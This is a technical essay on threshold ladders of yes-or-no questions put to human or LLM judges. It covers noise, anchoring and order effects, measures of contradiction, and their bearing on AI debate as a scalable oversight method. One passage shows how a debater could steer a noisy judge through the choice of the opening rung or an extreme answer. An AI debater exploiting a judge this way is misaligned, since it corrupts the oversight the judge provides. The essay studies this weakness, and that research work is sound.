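# Contradictory answers on a ladder of threshold questions: causes, repair and what they say about a judge

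## Threshold ladders and why contradictory answers matter

A threshold ladder is a series of yes-or-no questions about one value, with the thresholds in increasing order. Someone who wants to know how good a plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1, can ask for the number directly. They can also ask whether the plan's quality is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, and work out the number from where the answers change from yes to no. Each question is a rung of the ladder, and the person or language model answering is the judge. Judges do not always answer as though they had one number in mind. A judge may say that the plan's quality is not above 0.6 and then say that it is above 0.7, and no number fits both answers.

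### Why cut a graded judgement into yes-or-no questions

Part of the reason is that most machine-learning algorithms sort things into classes, so a researcher who wants a position on a scale often finds it easiest to ask for many two-way sortings. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, describe the usual method, which they trace to Li and Lin (2007). To guess a person's age from a photograph, a neural network answers a separate question for each age except the last, such as whether the person is older than 16 or older than 17. One of their photo collections covers ages 16 to 70, which makes 54 questions per face. The number of yeses then gives the age.

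Debate between AI systems gives another reason. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent wins. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, in which case agents that train to win should end up telling the truth. In the paper's one experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. It sided with the truth on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a digit beforehand.

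The judge's verdict in this game is a single bit, but Irving and colleagues saw uses for a score anywhere between −1 and 1. A losing debater who cares only about winning has reason to gamble on misleading arguments, and with scores such gambles would make the debater's result worse on average. Scores would also allow a handicap, as in Go, to offset any advantage from the order of speaking. But they wrote that "it is unclear how to ask for such scores" and suggested that a sufficiently noisy series of win-or-lose verdicts might serve instead.

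A ladder is one way to put a graded question to a debate judge. It splits "How good is this plan, from 0 to 1?" into nine debates, one per threshold. In each, one agent argues that the plan is above the threshold, the other argues that it is not, and the judge's task is the same as in any other debate. The 2018 paper contains a threshold question in an example about admitting ignorance, where two players debate whether the value of a game tree is at most 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, represent human judgement as a function that returns 0 or 1 for each question, and they state their results for yes-or-no problems. Such results apply to a graded question only once it is recast as yes-or-no questions, most naturally about thresholds.

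Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, did it differently. In their main model the answers are themselves numbers between 0 and 1, so that it covers "How likely is Y to be true?" and "To what degree is Y true?" along with plain yes-or-no questions. There are no thresholds. The judge hears the arguments, arrives at an expected value f̂ for the quantity, and rewards the debaters by distance. If they answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

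u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Suppose Alice answers 0.7, Bob answers 0.4, and the judge ends at 0.65. Alice is off by 0.05 and Bob by 0.25, so Alice earns 0.20. (The error of the debate is a separate quantity, the distance between the winning answer and the truth.)

This works in theory because Kovařík and Carey assume a judge who starts from correct probabilities over all possible worlds, updates them on each revealed fact, and can read f̂ off the result. Real judges can't read off f̂ this way. Even in the model, deciding who won is already a threshold question. Alice beats Bob exactly when f̂ is above 0.55, the midpoint between her answer of 0.7 and his of 0.4, so the debaters set the threshold by choosing their answers.

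No published debate experiment appears to run a full ladder. Usually the judge picks between two answers, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), or rules on whether one answer is correct, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the judge gives probabilities, but for two candidate answers rather than for points along a scale. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), which comes closest to a graded verdict, an advocate and a skeptic argue over the score an essay deserves, and a third model reads both arguments and assigns the score directly. Holding one debate per threshold therefore seems to be untested, and evidence about how judges behave on ladders has to come from other settings.

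### What counts as a contradiction

Any value above 0.7 is also above 0.6, so a judge who has a fixed value in mind and answers accurately will say yes on every rung below that value and no on all the others. The threshold at which such a judge changes from yes to no is called the switch point. If the rungs are a tenth apart, the answers show where it is only to within a tenth.

A violation is a yes on a higher rung together with a no on a lower one. Cao and colleagues give the example of a network that puts a person's age above 30 on one question and below 20 on an earlier one. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the answers in order of threshold, their condition for a ladder without violations is

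f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₙ.

Nine rungs allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of answers, and only ten satisfy this condition: all yes, all no, and the eight patterns with a single change from yes to no. The usual method of reading a position off the answers assumes that the judge has produced one of these ten. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and guarantees the correct category only from "consistent answers" to the threshold questions.

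A judge can also answer each rung with a probability, such as 80% that the plan's value is above 0.6. Any value above 0.7 is also above 0.6, so "above 0.7" cannot be more probable than "above 0.6". A judge therefore commits a violation by giving a higher probability to a higher rung. Probabilities can expose contradictions that yes-or-no answers hide. For example, 80% for "above 0.6" and 90% for "above 0.7" is a violation, but both answers round to yes, which is consistent. If the probabilities never rise along the ladder, rounding them at 50% never creates a violation.

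A designer can build a neural network so that it never gives contradictory answers. Cao and colleagues do this by making all the questions share one set of weights, so that the questions differ only in their thresholds. Nobody can build this constraint into a person, or into a language model that answers each rung in a separate conversation.

### From answers to a number

Take a fixed value v between 0 and 1 and let a threshold t slide from 0 up to 1. The statement "v is above t" is true until t reaches v and false from then on, so it holds over a stretch of length v. Write 1{v > t} for a quantity that equals 1 while the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Then

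v = ∫₀¹ 1{v > t} dt.

Now let the value be uncertain, call it V, and average both sides over everything it might be. The average of a quantity that is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false is just the probability of the statement, which gives

E[V] = ∫₀¹ P(V > t) dt.

The mean of a value on [0,1] is the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold t, the probability that the value is above t. Someone who knew this probability for every t could compute the mean without asking for the value itself.

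A ladder gives the height of that curve at a few points only, and the area has to come from those. The ordinary trapezoid rule adds up the heights at the rungs, adds half the height at each end of the scale, and multiplies by the spacing. The ends need no questions, since one can take the value to be above 0 (height 1) and it is never above 1 (height 0). For rungs at 0.1 to 0.9, with probability answers p₁ to p₉, this comes to

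0.1 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) + 0.05.

If the judge gives 100%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0%, the probabilities sum to 5.3 and the estimated mean is 0.58.

With yes-or-no answers, the sum is the number of yeses. The count reading is that number multiplied by the spacing of the rungs, plus half a spacing. A judge who says yes from 0.1 to 0.6 and no from 0.7 up has placed the value between 0.6 and 0.7, and the count reading is 6 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65, the middle of that interval. If there are no violations and the judge has a single value in mind, the reading is within 0.05 of that value. Cao and colleagues use the same count in their formula for the predicted rank, which is one plus the number of yeses. If the ranks divide the scale into ten equal intervals, six yeses give the seventh rank, which is again the interval from 0.6 to 0.7.

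The derivation covered only answers that some value, or some spread of values, could have produced. The same arithmetic can be applied to contradictory answers, but for them the count reading is a convention that needs its own justification, such as a reason to think that the judge's errors are random.

### One ladder, two searches

Here is a judge with one violation:

| Is the value above … | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
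|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes on all five | **no** | **yes** | no on both |

There are six yeses, so the count reading is 0.65, the same as for the judge who switched cleanly after 0.6. But a value of 0.65 makes this judge wrong twice, once for denying "above 0.6" and once for affirming "above 0.7". A value of 0.55 makes the judge wrong only at 0.7, and a value of 0.75 only at 0.6. The count reading is a compromise between these two values, which may be sensible when there is no reason to prefer either, but any repair that overrules just one answer has to choose between them.

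Someone who counts the answers has at least seen all nine. But nine debates is a lot for one number, and the obvious way to run fewer is a binary search: ask about a rung near the middle, drop the rungs that the answer settles, and repeat with the rest. Nine rungs then take three or four questions. Irving and colleagues use halving in a similar way for a problem in arithmetic. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number. She splits the range in two and commits to a count for each half, Bob points to a half where her count is false, and they go on until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Halving is safe there because the true counts of the two halves add up to the true total and the judge only has to get the sums and one simple test right, whereas every halving on a ladder depends on the judge's opinion.

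Suppose a questioner starts at 0.5 with the judge in the table. The judge answers yes at 0.5, yes at 0.7 and no at 0.8, so the search puts the value between 0.7 and 0.8. A second questioner starts at 0.6 and gets a no, then goes down to 0.3 (yes) and up to 0.5 (yes), which puts the value between 0.5 and 0.6. A plan that needs a value of 0.7 would go ahead after the first search but not after the second, even though the judge has not changed any answers.

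Neither questioner has any hint that something is wrong, because a binary search cannot produce contradictory answers, however erratic the judge is. Each new question lies above every rung the judge has affirmed and below every rung the judge has denied, so either answer fits all the earlier ones. The absence of contradictions in a binary search is therefore no evidence that the judge is consistent.

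On this ladder the outcome depends only on whether 0.6 or 0.7 comes up first. Any search has to ask about one of them, and after the answer it never asks about the other. Whoever picks the opening question therefore has some influence over the result, and a great deal if they know the judge's habits. In a debate, that person could be a debater. Under the rule that the nearer answer wins, the judge in the table could decide which answer is nearer by saying whether the value is above the midpoint. Bob answers 0.5. If Alice answers 0.7, the midpoint is 0.6, the judge says no, and Bob wins. If she answers 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7, the judge says yes, and she wins, so she does better with the more extreme claim. This could not happen with the ideal judge of Kovařík and Carey, who compares both answers with a single f̂.

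The search is also fragile in a way that the count is not. Li and colleagues built their debate protocol around a similar concern. In their example, a claim stands if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose the claim is false. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one paper at random from her list of supporters. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one bad paper is enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Their rules let Bob win by showing that an argument is that sensitive, on the ground that human judgement is too fuzzy to rely on so heavily at each step.

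The parallel with ladders is loose, but the same test is easy to apply. Changing any one answer in the table moves the count reading by 0.1. If the answer at 0.5 changes to no, the first questioner turns downward, hears yes at 0.3 and 0.4, and finishes between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of between 0.7 and 0.8. That one slip shifts the result by 0.3, and the later questions cannot correct it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a rough check, that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes their payoffs a good deal. The same check applies to the order of the rungs. Together, the two searches above cover five different rungs, and comparing their answers shows the no at 0.6 and the yes at 0.7. Asking about the other four rungs would show that this is the only violation on the ladder.

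## How random error produces violations

A judge who is unsure of the value can contradict themselves on a ladder just because their impression of it shifts a little between questions, even if they are not confused, biased or careless.

### A judge with a noisy value

Suppose the judge has a value v in mind but cannot consult it exactly. On each rung the judge's impression is v plus a random error, and the judge says yes if the impression is above the threshold t. Let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let the error on one rung have no connection with the error on any other. The judge says yes whenever the error is larger than t − v. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, this gives

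P(yes at t) = Φ((v − t)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Plotted against t, this is the judge's response curve. It falls in an S-shape from near 1 to near 0 and passes through one half at t = v. The noise s sets how steep it is: the probability of a yes is 84% at a distance s below v and 16% at a distance s above.

A violation on two rungs a and b, with a below b, takes a yes at b and a no at a. The errors are independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

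P(violation) = Φ((v − b)/s) × Φ((a − v)/s).

Take v = 0.65, s = 0.1 and four rungs:

| Rung | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 93% | 69% | 31% | 7% |

The judge wrongly affirms "above 0.7" 31% of the time and wrongly denies "above 0.6" equally often. It makes both errors together about 9.5% of the time.

Adding up the chances of a violation for each pair would count some ladders twice, so it is easier to calculate how often a ladder has no violation. Five patterns have none. The correct one (yes, yes, no, no) has a probability of 41.6%. One yes followed by three noes has a probability of 18.6%, as does three yeses followed by one no, and all-yes and all-no have 1.3% each. These sum to 81.5%, so the remaining 18.5% of ladders have at least one violation.

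The same sum shows that about 40% of ladders have no violations but are wrong, meaning at least one answer does not fit the value 0.65. For this judge, wrong ladders without a violation are therefore about twice as common as those with one.

### Thurstone's version

The idea is nearly a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. His examples were weights, shades of grey and specimens of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and he called the standard deviation of these fluctuations its discriminal dispersion. If two specimens have typical impressions S₁ and S₂ and dispersions σ₁ and σ₂, his law is

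S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement, and x₁₂ is the z-score for how often the observer prefers the first specimen. If the observer prefers it 69% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.5.

On a ladder, the second specimen is a number, such as 0.6. If the judge's idea of 0.6 never fluctuates, σ₂ is zero and the law reduces to the response curve above, with s equal to σ₁. But a judge may have no firm idea of what 0.6 means for the quality of a plan, and then s combines both fluctuations. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone distinguished the dispersion of a single stimulus from the ordinary error of observation, which combines the dispersions of two stimuli.

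Thurstone's law does not require the judge to be right. *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that qualities such as excellence have no external measure, so the proportions in the law are of similar judgements, not correct ones. Likewise, the v in the ladder model is the centre of the judge's own impressions, and it could be 0.65 for a plan whose true value is 0.3.

The normal curve is also a convenience. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) uses a general form in which the chance of choosing one option over another is f(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in value, λ is the difficulty of the choice, and f is any symmetric rising function. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that the normal curve (the probit model) and the logistic curve (the logit model) are special cases of the wider family. Using the logistic curve instead of the normal changes the percentages somewhat but not the argument.

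The assumption that s is the same on every rung is more doubtful. In *The Phi Gamma Hypothesis*, Thurstone objected to a similar assumption about physical stimuli, because the smallest difference people can detect usually grows with the size of the stimulus. A judge of plans might likewise be surer about very bad plans than about middling ones.

### Noise, spacing and position

With the value held at 0.65, the violation rate rises quickly with s:

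| Noise s | Pair 0.6/0.7 | Ladder 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 41% |
| no limit (coin flips) | 25% | 69% |

The last row shows the upper limit for random error, a judge who flips a coin on every rung. Such a judge contradicts themselves on a quarter of all pairs on average. With nine rungs, they would produce at least one violation 98% of the time, because only ten of the 512 possible answer patterns have none.

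The rate depends on the size of s relative to the spacing of the rungs, so a finer ladder makes the same judge look worse. Adding rungs at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 to the example, with s still at 0.1, raises the share of ladders with a violation from 18.5% to 55%. Extending the ladder outward raises it much less. The full ladder from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 has five more rungs than the example, but its rate is only 19.6%, because the judge almost never errs on thresholds far from 0.65.

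The position of v matters for the same reason. For the pair 0.6/0.7, the violation rate is highest, at 9.5%, when v is halfway between the two rungs, and falls to 7.9% when v is 0.6 and 1.9% when v is 0.5. Over the whole nine-rung ladder these differences nearly cancel, and the rate is 19.6% whether v is 0.6 or 0.65. They don't cancel at the ends of the scale. At v = 0.05 the rate drops to about 5%, because the only doubtful rungs are above v. The same judge can therefore have very different violation rates on two batches of plans if one batch consists mostly of hopeless plans.

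Experiments that weren't designed as ladders fit this picture loosely. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers, obeys the laws of probability, and found that its violations were concentrated where its answer was uncertain. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) asked language models to rule on the same material under a strict policy and a lenient one, which amounts to a ladder of two rungs. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one, rather than the reverse, which would be a violation.

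The noise model gives similar figures if the rungs are far apart. For v = 0.65, s = 0.1 and rungs at 0.5 and 0.8, the judge gives different answers on the two rungs 88% of the time, and 99.5% of those differences are in the right direction. With rungs at 0.6 and 0.7, only 83% of the differences would be in the right direction. But the safety result does not show that the judges had little noise, since there is another way to get almost no violations.

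### One error for the whole ladder

If the judge instead draws a single error at the start and keeps it for every rung, violations never occur, because some single value fits all the answers. With an error of +0.12, for example, the judge answers the entire ladder as though the value were 0.77, saying yes up to 0.7 and no from 0.8.

Sharing the error across rungs does not make the answers more accurate. The probability of a yes on any given rung is still Φ((v − t)/s), so someone who asked about only one rung per plan could not tell a judge with shared error from one with independent errors, however many plans they used. On the four-rung ladder with v = 0.65 and s = 0.1, about 62% of ladders contain a wrong answer when the error is shared, against 58% when the errors are independent.

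The count reading is worse when the error is shared. On the nine-rung ladder, its standard deviation around v is about 0.075 with independent errors and 0.104 with a shared one. Independent errors partly cancel because a wrong yes on one rung can offset a wrong no on another, whereas a shared error moves every answer the same way.

Real judges probably have both shared and independent error. If each accounts for half of the variance, the errors on two rungs have a correlation of 0.5, and the pair 0.6/0.7 produces a violation 3.6% of the time instead of 9.5%. Each answer is still as noisy as before. Statisticians can fit correlated errors with a multivariate probit model, but *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) says the estimation is not straightforward.

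### Where the two kinds come from

Thurstone described a source of shared error in people. Someone who looks at two handwriting specimens in "a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" will see more excellence in both. In his comparisons the generosity mostly cancels, since it raises both sides. On a ladder it does not, because a good mood improves the plan but leaves the number 0.6 where it was. Fatigue, a misread paragraph or a generally strict standard would act in the same way on someone who answers all the rungs in one sitting. Independent error needs something that changes between rungs, such as a different consideration coming to mind each time. (A pull from the threshold itself, or anchoring, is neither kind.)

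Sampling is the obvious source of independent error in a language model. The model draws each next word at random from a set of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If every rung goes to the model in a separate call, each call makes its own draws. The effect varies widely between set-ups. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), judges at temperature 0 agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots.

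Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both kinds of error in the same judges. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000, at temperature 0.7. Repeated scores of one essay by one judge had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The judges also differed in overall severity, with a standard deviation of 64 points, and disagreed consistently about particular essays, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, and changed average severity by no more than 9 points.

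Nobody asked these judges threshold questions, but their figures can go into the noise model. If the rungs were 100 points apart and only the 43-point error changed between them, just 1% to 2% of ladders would contain a violation. The severity and the stable disagreements, which together have a standard deviation of almost 90 points, would shift the whole ladder without causing violations.

Putting questions into the same context can turn independent error into shared error. When Sunkavalli had the judges score five aspects of an essay in separate calls instead of one, the median correlation that remained between the aspects after controlling for essay quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16. When all the scores come from a single call, one overall impression seems to influence them all, and the same would plausibly happen with nine rungs. The test was exploratory and used six cheap models, five of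 which showed the reduction. The effect also does not hold for every kind of model. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, tested small models that read a text and return probabilities for a whole batch of questions in one request, and for 19 of the 21 models the other questions in the batch made little or no difference to an answer.

All 22 of Feng's self-hosted models returned identical answers when Feng sent the same request three times, so they had no sampling noise. They could still contradict themselves on a ladder, because "more than 3" and "more than 4" are different inputs and a model can have a quirk on one that it doesn't have on the other. Across the rungs, such quirks may look like independent draws, but asking the same ladder again would reproduce the same violation.

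Some evidence suggests that repeatable errors of this sort outweigh sampling noise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts in several wordings and, as a control, asked the identical question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed two models' instability when judging pairs of answers. For the smaller model, on the harder test set, the instability score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379. The GPT models are old by now and neither experiment used ladders, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, a contradictory ladder from a language model is not necessarily caused by random sampling.

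### Measuring violations

The simplest measure is the share of ladders with at least one violation. Another is the number of inverted pairs, meaning pairs of rungs whose answers contradict each other. A third is the fewest answers that someone would have to flip to remove every violation. Here are three ladders with six yeses each, and so with the same count reading of 0.65:

| Ladder | Rungs with a yes | Rungs with a no | Inverted pairs | Fewest flips |
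|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 | 4 | 2 |

The share of affected ladders counts all three the same. It also rises with the number of rungs, as in the finer ladder above, so it can't be compared fairly across ladders of different lengths.

B is the worst by number of inverted pairs, because its one stray answer conflicts with all six yeses. The noise model gives some support for this ranking. With v = 0.65 and s = 0.1, a no at 0.1 has a probability of about two in a hundred million, so B almost certainly contains another kind of slip, such as a misread question. The fewest flips needed for a repair doesn't depend on how far out of place an answer is, so A and B tie on that measure. C is the worst on it because no single correction can repair it.

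The average share of inverted pairs can be low even when many ladders contain a violation. In the four-rung example, 3.9% of pairs are inverted on average, but 18.5% of ladders have a violation. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found a similar gap for a different kind of contradiction, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The average violation rate was under 5%, but nearly half of the documents had at least one violation.

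*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) calls the share of inverted pairs "ranking loss". It applies this measure to the rates at which a judge agrees with people at 20 confidence thresholds, where a random order would score about 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, coin flips score only 0.25, because two equal answers never form an inverted pair.

When the answers are probabilities, one can measure the size of a violation. A violation is a rise in probability from a lower rung to a higher one, so one can add up the rises between neighbouring rungs or take the largest rise between any two. Feng uses the largest rise. Fluri and colleagues computed a rank correlation ρ between forecasts and years for quantities that can only move one way, such as sports records, and scored the violation as (1 − ρ)/2. On a ladder, the corresponding score is 0 when the probabilities fall at every step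 from the lowest rung to the highest, and 1 when they rise at every step.

| Ladder | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Inverted pairs | Summed drop | Largest drop | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| E | 90% | 30% | 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| F | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The number of inverted pairs and the rank score don't depend on the size of the drops, and F is the worst of the three on both, although its probabilities barely move. E is the worst on both the largest drop and the summed drop. The largest drop depends on only one pair, so D's second contradiction adds no penalty. The summed drop can be the same for one large contradiction as for several small ones.

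Some tolerance for tiny drops seems sensible, and Feng ignores anything up to 0.05. F still fails that test because its lowest and highest rungs differ by 0.06. Each step is only 0.02, so a check of neighbouring rungs alone would miss the violation. Feng also reports a graded score that counts only the excess over the tolerance, and by that measure F's violation is negligible next to E's.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, objected that measures like these treat a gap of ten percentage points the same everywhere on the scale. They proposed scoring a set of forecasts by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it, under a standard logarithmic betting rule. For a lower rung with probability p and a higher rung with a larger probability q, the guaranteed profit works out to

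−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

With 50% on the lower rung and 60% on the higher, this is about 0.010. With 1% and 11% it is about 0.057, nearly six times as much, although the difference between the rungs is 0.10 in both cases. Whether the second contradiction is worse depends on how the probabilities are used. It matters a good deal to someone betting on rare events, but a change of 0.10 on any rung has the same effect on the trapezoid estimate of the mean value.

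## How anchors, wording and order produce violations

People's estimates drift toward numbers they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Every question on a ladder contains a number that could act as an anchor. In the simplest model, numbers from earlier questions can produce a violation, but the number in the current question cannot.

### The number in the question

Suppose a judge with the value v hears the threshold t, and the value moves a fraction w of the way toward it:

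v′ = (1 − w)v + wt.

The judge then compares v′ with t. Subtracting t from both sides gives

v′ − t = (1 − w)(v − t).

As long as w is less than 1, v′ is above t exactly when v is. With v = 0.65 and w = 0.3, the question "is it above 0.7?" raises the value to 0.665, and the answer is still no. The question "is it above 0.6?" lowers it to 0.635, and the answer is still yes.

The pull does make violations more likely if random error enters after it. The margin on each of these rungs shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035 while the error stays the same size, which has the same effect as raising the noise s from 0.1 to 0.143. The chance of a violation rises from 9.5% to about 13% on the pair 0.6/0.7, and from 18.5% to about 31% on the four-rung ladder. If the error comes first, as when the judge misremembers the plan and then hears the threshold, the pull doesn't change the chance of a violation, because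 it can't carry the mistaken value across the threshold either.

All this assumes that the pull stops short of the threshold. A judge asked "is it above 0.7?" might instead think of so many of the plan's merits that the estimate overshoots 0.7. If every threshold above the judge's value raises it by 0.08 and every threshold below lowers it by 0.08, a judge at 0.65 moves to 0.73 when asked about 0.7 and to 0.57 when asked about 0.6. The judge then says the plan is above 0.7 but not above 0.6, which is a violation even without noise.

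### Numbers from earlier questions

Now suppose the value moves toward a number a from the previous question, so that v′ = (1 − w)v + wa. With v = 0.65 and w = 0.3 again, if the rung 0.7 comes right after 0.9, the value becomes 0.725 and the judge says yes. If the rung 0.6 comes right after 0.1, the value becomes 0.485 and the judge says no. The same contradiction occurs for any judge whose value lies between about 0.61 and 0.81.

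To contradict themselves on two rungs, the judge must have a value above the higher threshold on one occasion and no higher than the lower threshold on the other. The value must therefore move by more than the gap between the rungs. Here the gap is 0.1, and the value moves by the weight w times the difference between the two earlier numbers, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With the nine rungs from 0.1 to 0.9, a weight below 0.125 cannot produce a contradiction without noise.

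The same condition applies to any influence on the judge, whether a number, a word or an argument. If it shifts the value equally on every rung, it acts like shared error and only moves the switch point. It can reverse two answers only if its shifts on the two rungs differ by more than the gap between those rungs.

A ladder asked in ascending order passes this test. Each threshold follows the one just below it, so the pull is always slightly downward and the switch point falls by about 0.04 (with w = 0.3). In descending order it rises by the same amount. A judge with the value 0.62 would say yes up to 0.5 in ascending order and up to 0.6 in descending order, which gives count readings of 0.55 and 0.65. Neither ladder contains a violation, so the shift can be detected only by comparing the two.

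In a random order, the pull varies from rung to rung. For the judge at 0.65, one in eight possible orders of the nine rungs produces a violation, again without noise. On a ladder, shuffling, a common precaution against order effects, therefore turns a hidden shift into occasional visible contradictions.

Surveys that ask what people would pay for something like a cleaner lake often use two steps. The interviewer names a price, then a higher one if the respondent says yes or a lower one if the respondent says no. Economists call it starting-point bias if the first price pulls the second answer toward it. Suppose two respondents both start with a value of 0.65 on some scale. The first hears 0.3 and then 0.6, and says no to 0.6 because the value has dropped to 0.545. The other hears 0.9 and then 0.6, and says yes to 0.6 because the value has risen to 0.725. Neither has contradicted themselves,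 so the bias shows up only as a difference between people who started in different places, and a binary search on a ladder has the same weakness.

### How strong the pull is

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. A difference of 55 in the anchor moved the answer by 20, a weight of 0.36 in the model above. A weight that large would be more than enough to reverse answers on a ladder. But the participants presumably had little idea of the true figure, and a judge who has just read a plan has more information to use.

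The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues is closer to a judge's work. Eight language models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score. That score was random and always below 4, the pass mark. With the note, the average score dropped by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

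A drop of this kind could shift a whole ladder without contradictions. Violations depend on how much the new score moves when the number in the note changes, and two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 differ in their results on this. On a piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 without the note and 4.36 with it, and it made little difference whether the earlier score in the note was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27. A weight of 0.27 predicts an average drop of 0.47, close to the actual drop of 0.43, so the weighted average describes this case fairly well. However, each test used a single text, and neither included an anchor above the judge's own score.

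On the same summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues told the model to disregard earlier scores. The drop was 0.46, no better than before, and they concluded that the warning didn't help. But the dependence on the earlier number did fall, from 0.27 to about zero. On a ladder, a judge who responded this way would be too harsh on every rung that follows another number, but the value of that number would no longer cause contradictions. Asking for a step-by-step analysis raised the dependence to 0.51 and the drop to 0.63.

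*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning, which reduced anchoring more than any other remedy it tested, although none eliminated it. Its tests included the standard two-step procedure, in which the model first says whether a quantity is above or below the anchor and then estimates it. The first step is a threshold question like those on a ladder, and the anchoring bias appears in the model's next answer.

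An earlier score from another grader is also evidence about the plan, and the models could not tell that it was random. An earlier threshold does not assess the plan, so it may well have a weaker anchoring effect. The effect probably also varies from plan to plan. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate, while models can resist an anchor when they are confident and wrong. If that holds for judges, anchoring and random error will tend to affect the same ladders, those for plans the judge is unsure about.

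In a single conversation, the judge also sees its own earlier answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier verdict affects the classification of messages from a compliance system. GPT-4.1 classified 76% of 219 messages correctly, but only 68% when each message came with a wrong label presented as the result of an earlier check. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

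A judge who tends to repeat the last answer can contradict themselves on a shuffled ladder. Suppose a yes raises the judge's value by 0.06 on the next question and a no lowers it by 0.06. A judge at 0.65 will then affirm "above 0.7" after a yes and deny "above 0.6" after a no. Ascending order produces no violation, but repeating yes raises the point where the judge switches to no, while the smaller numbers in earlier questions lower it. These two effects can cancel, so agreement between ascending and descending ladders does not prove that the judge ignores earlier questions and answers.

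### "Above", "at most" and the lean toward yes

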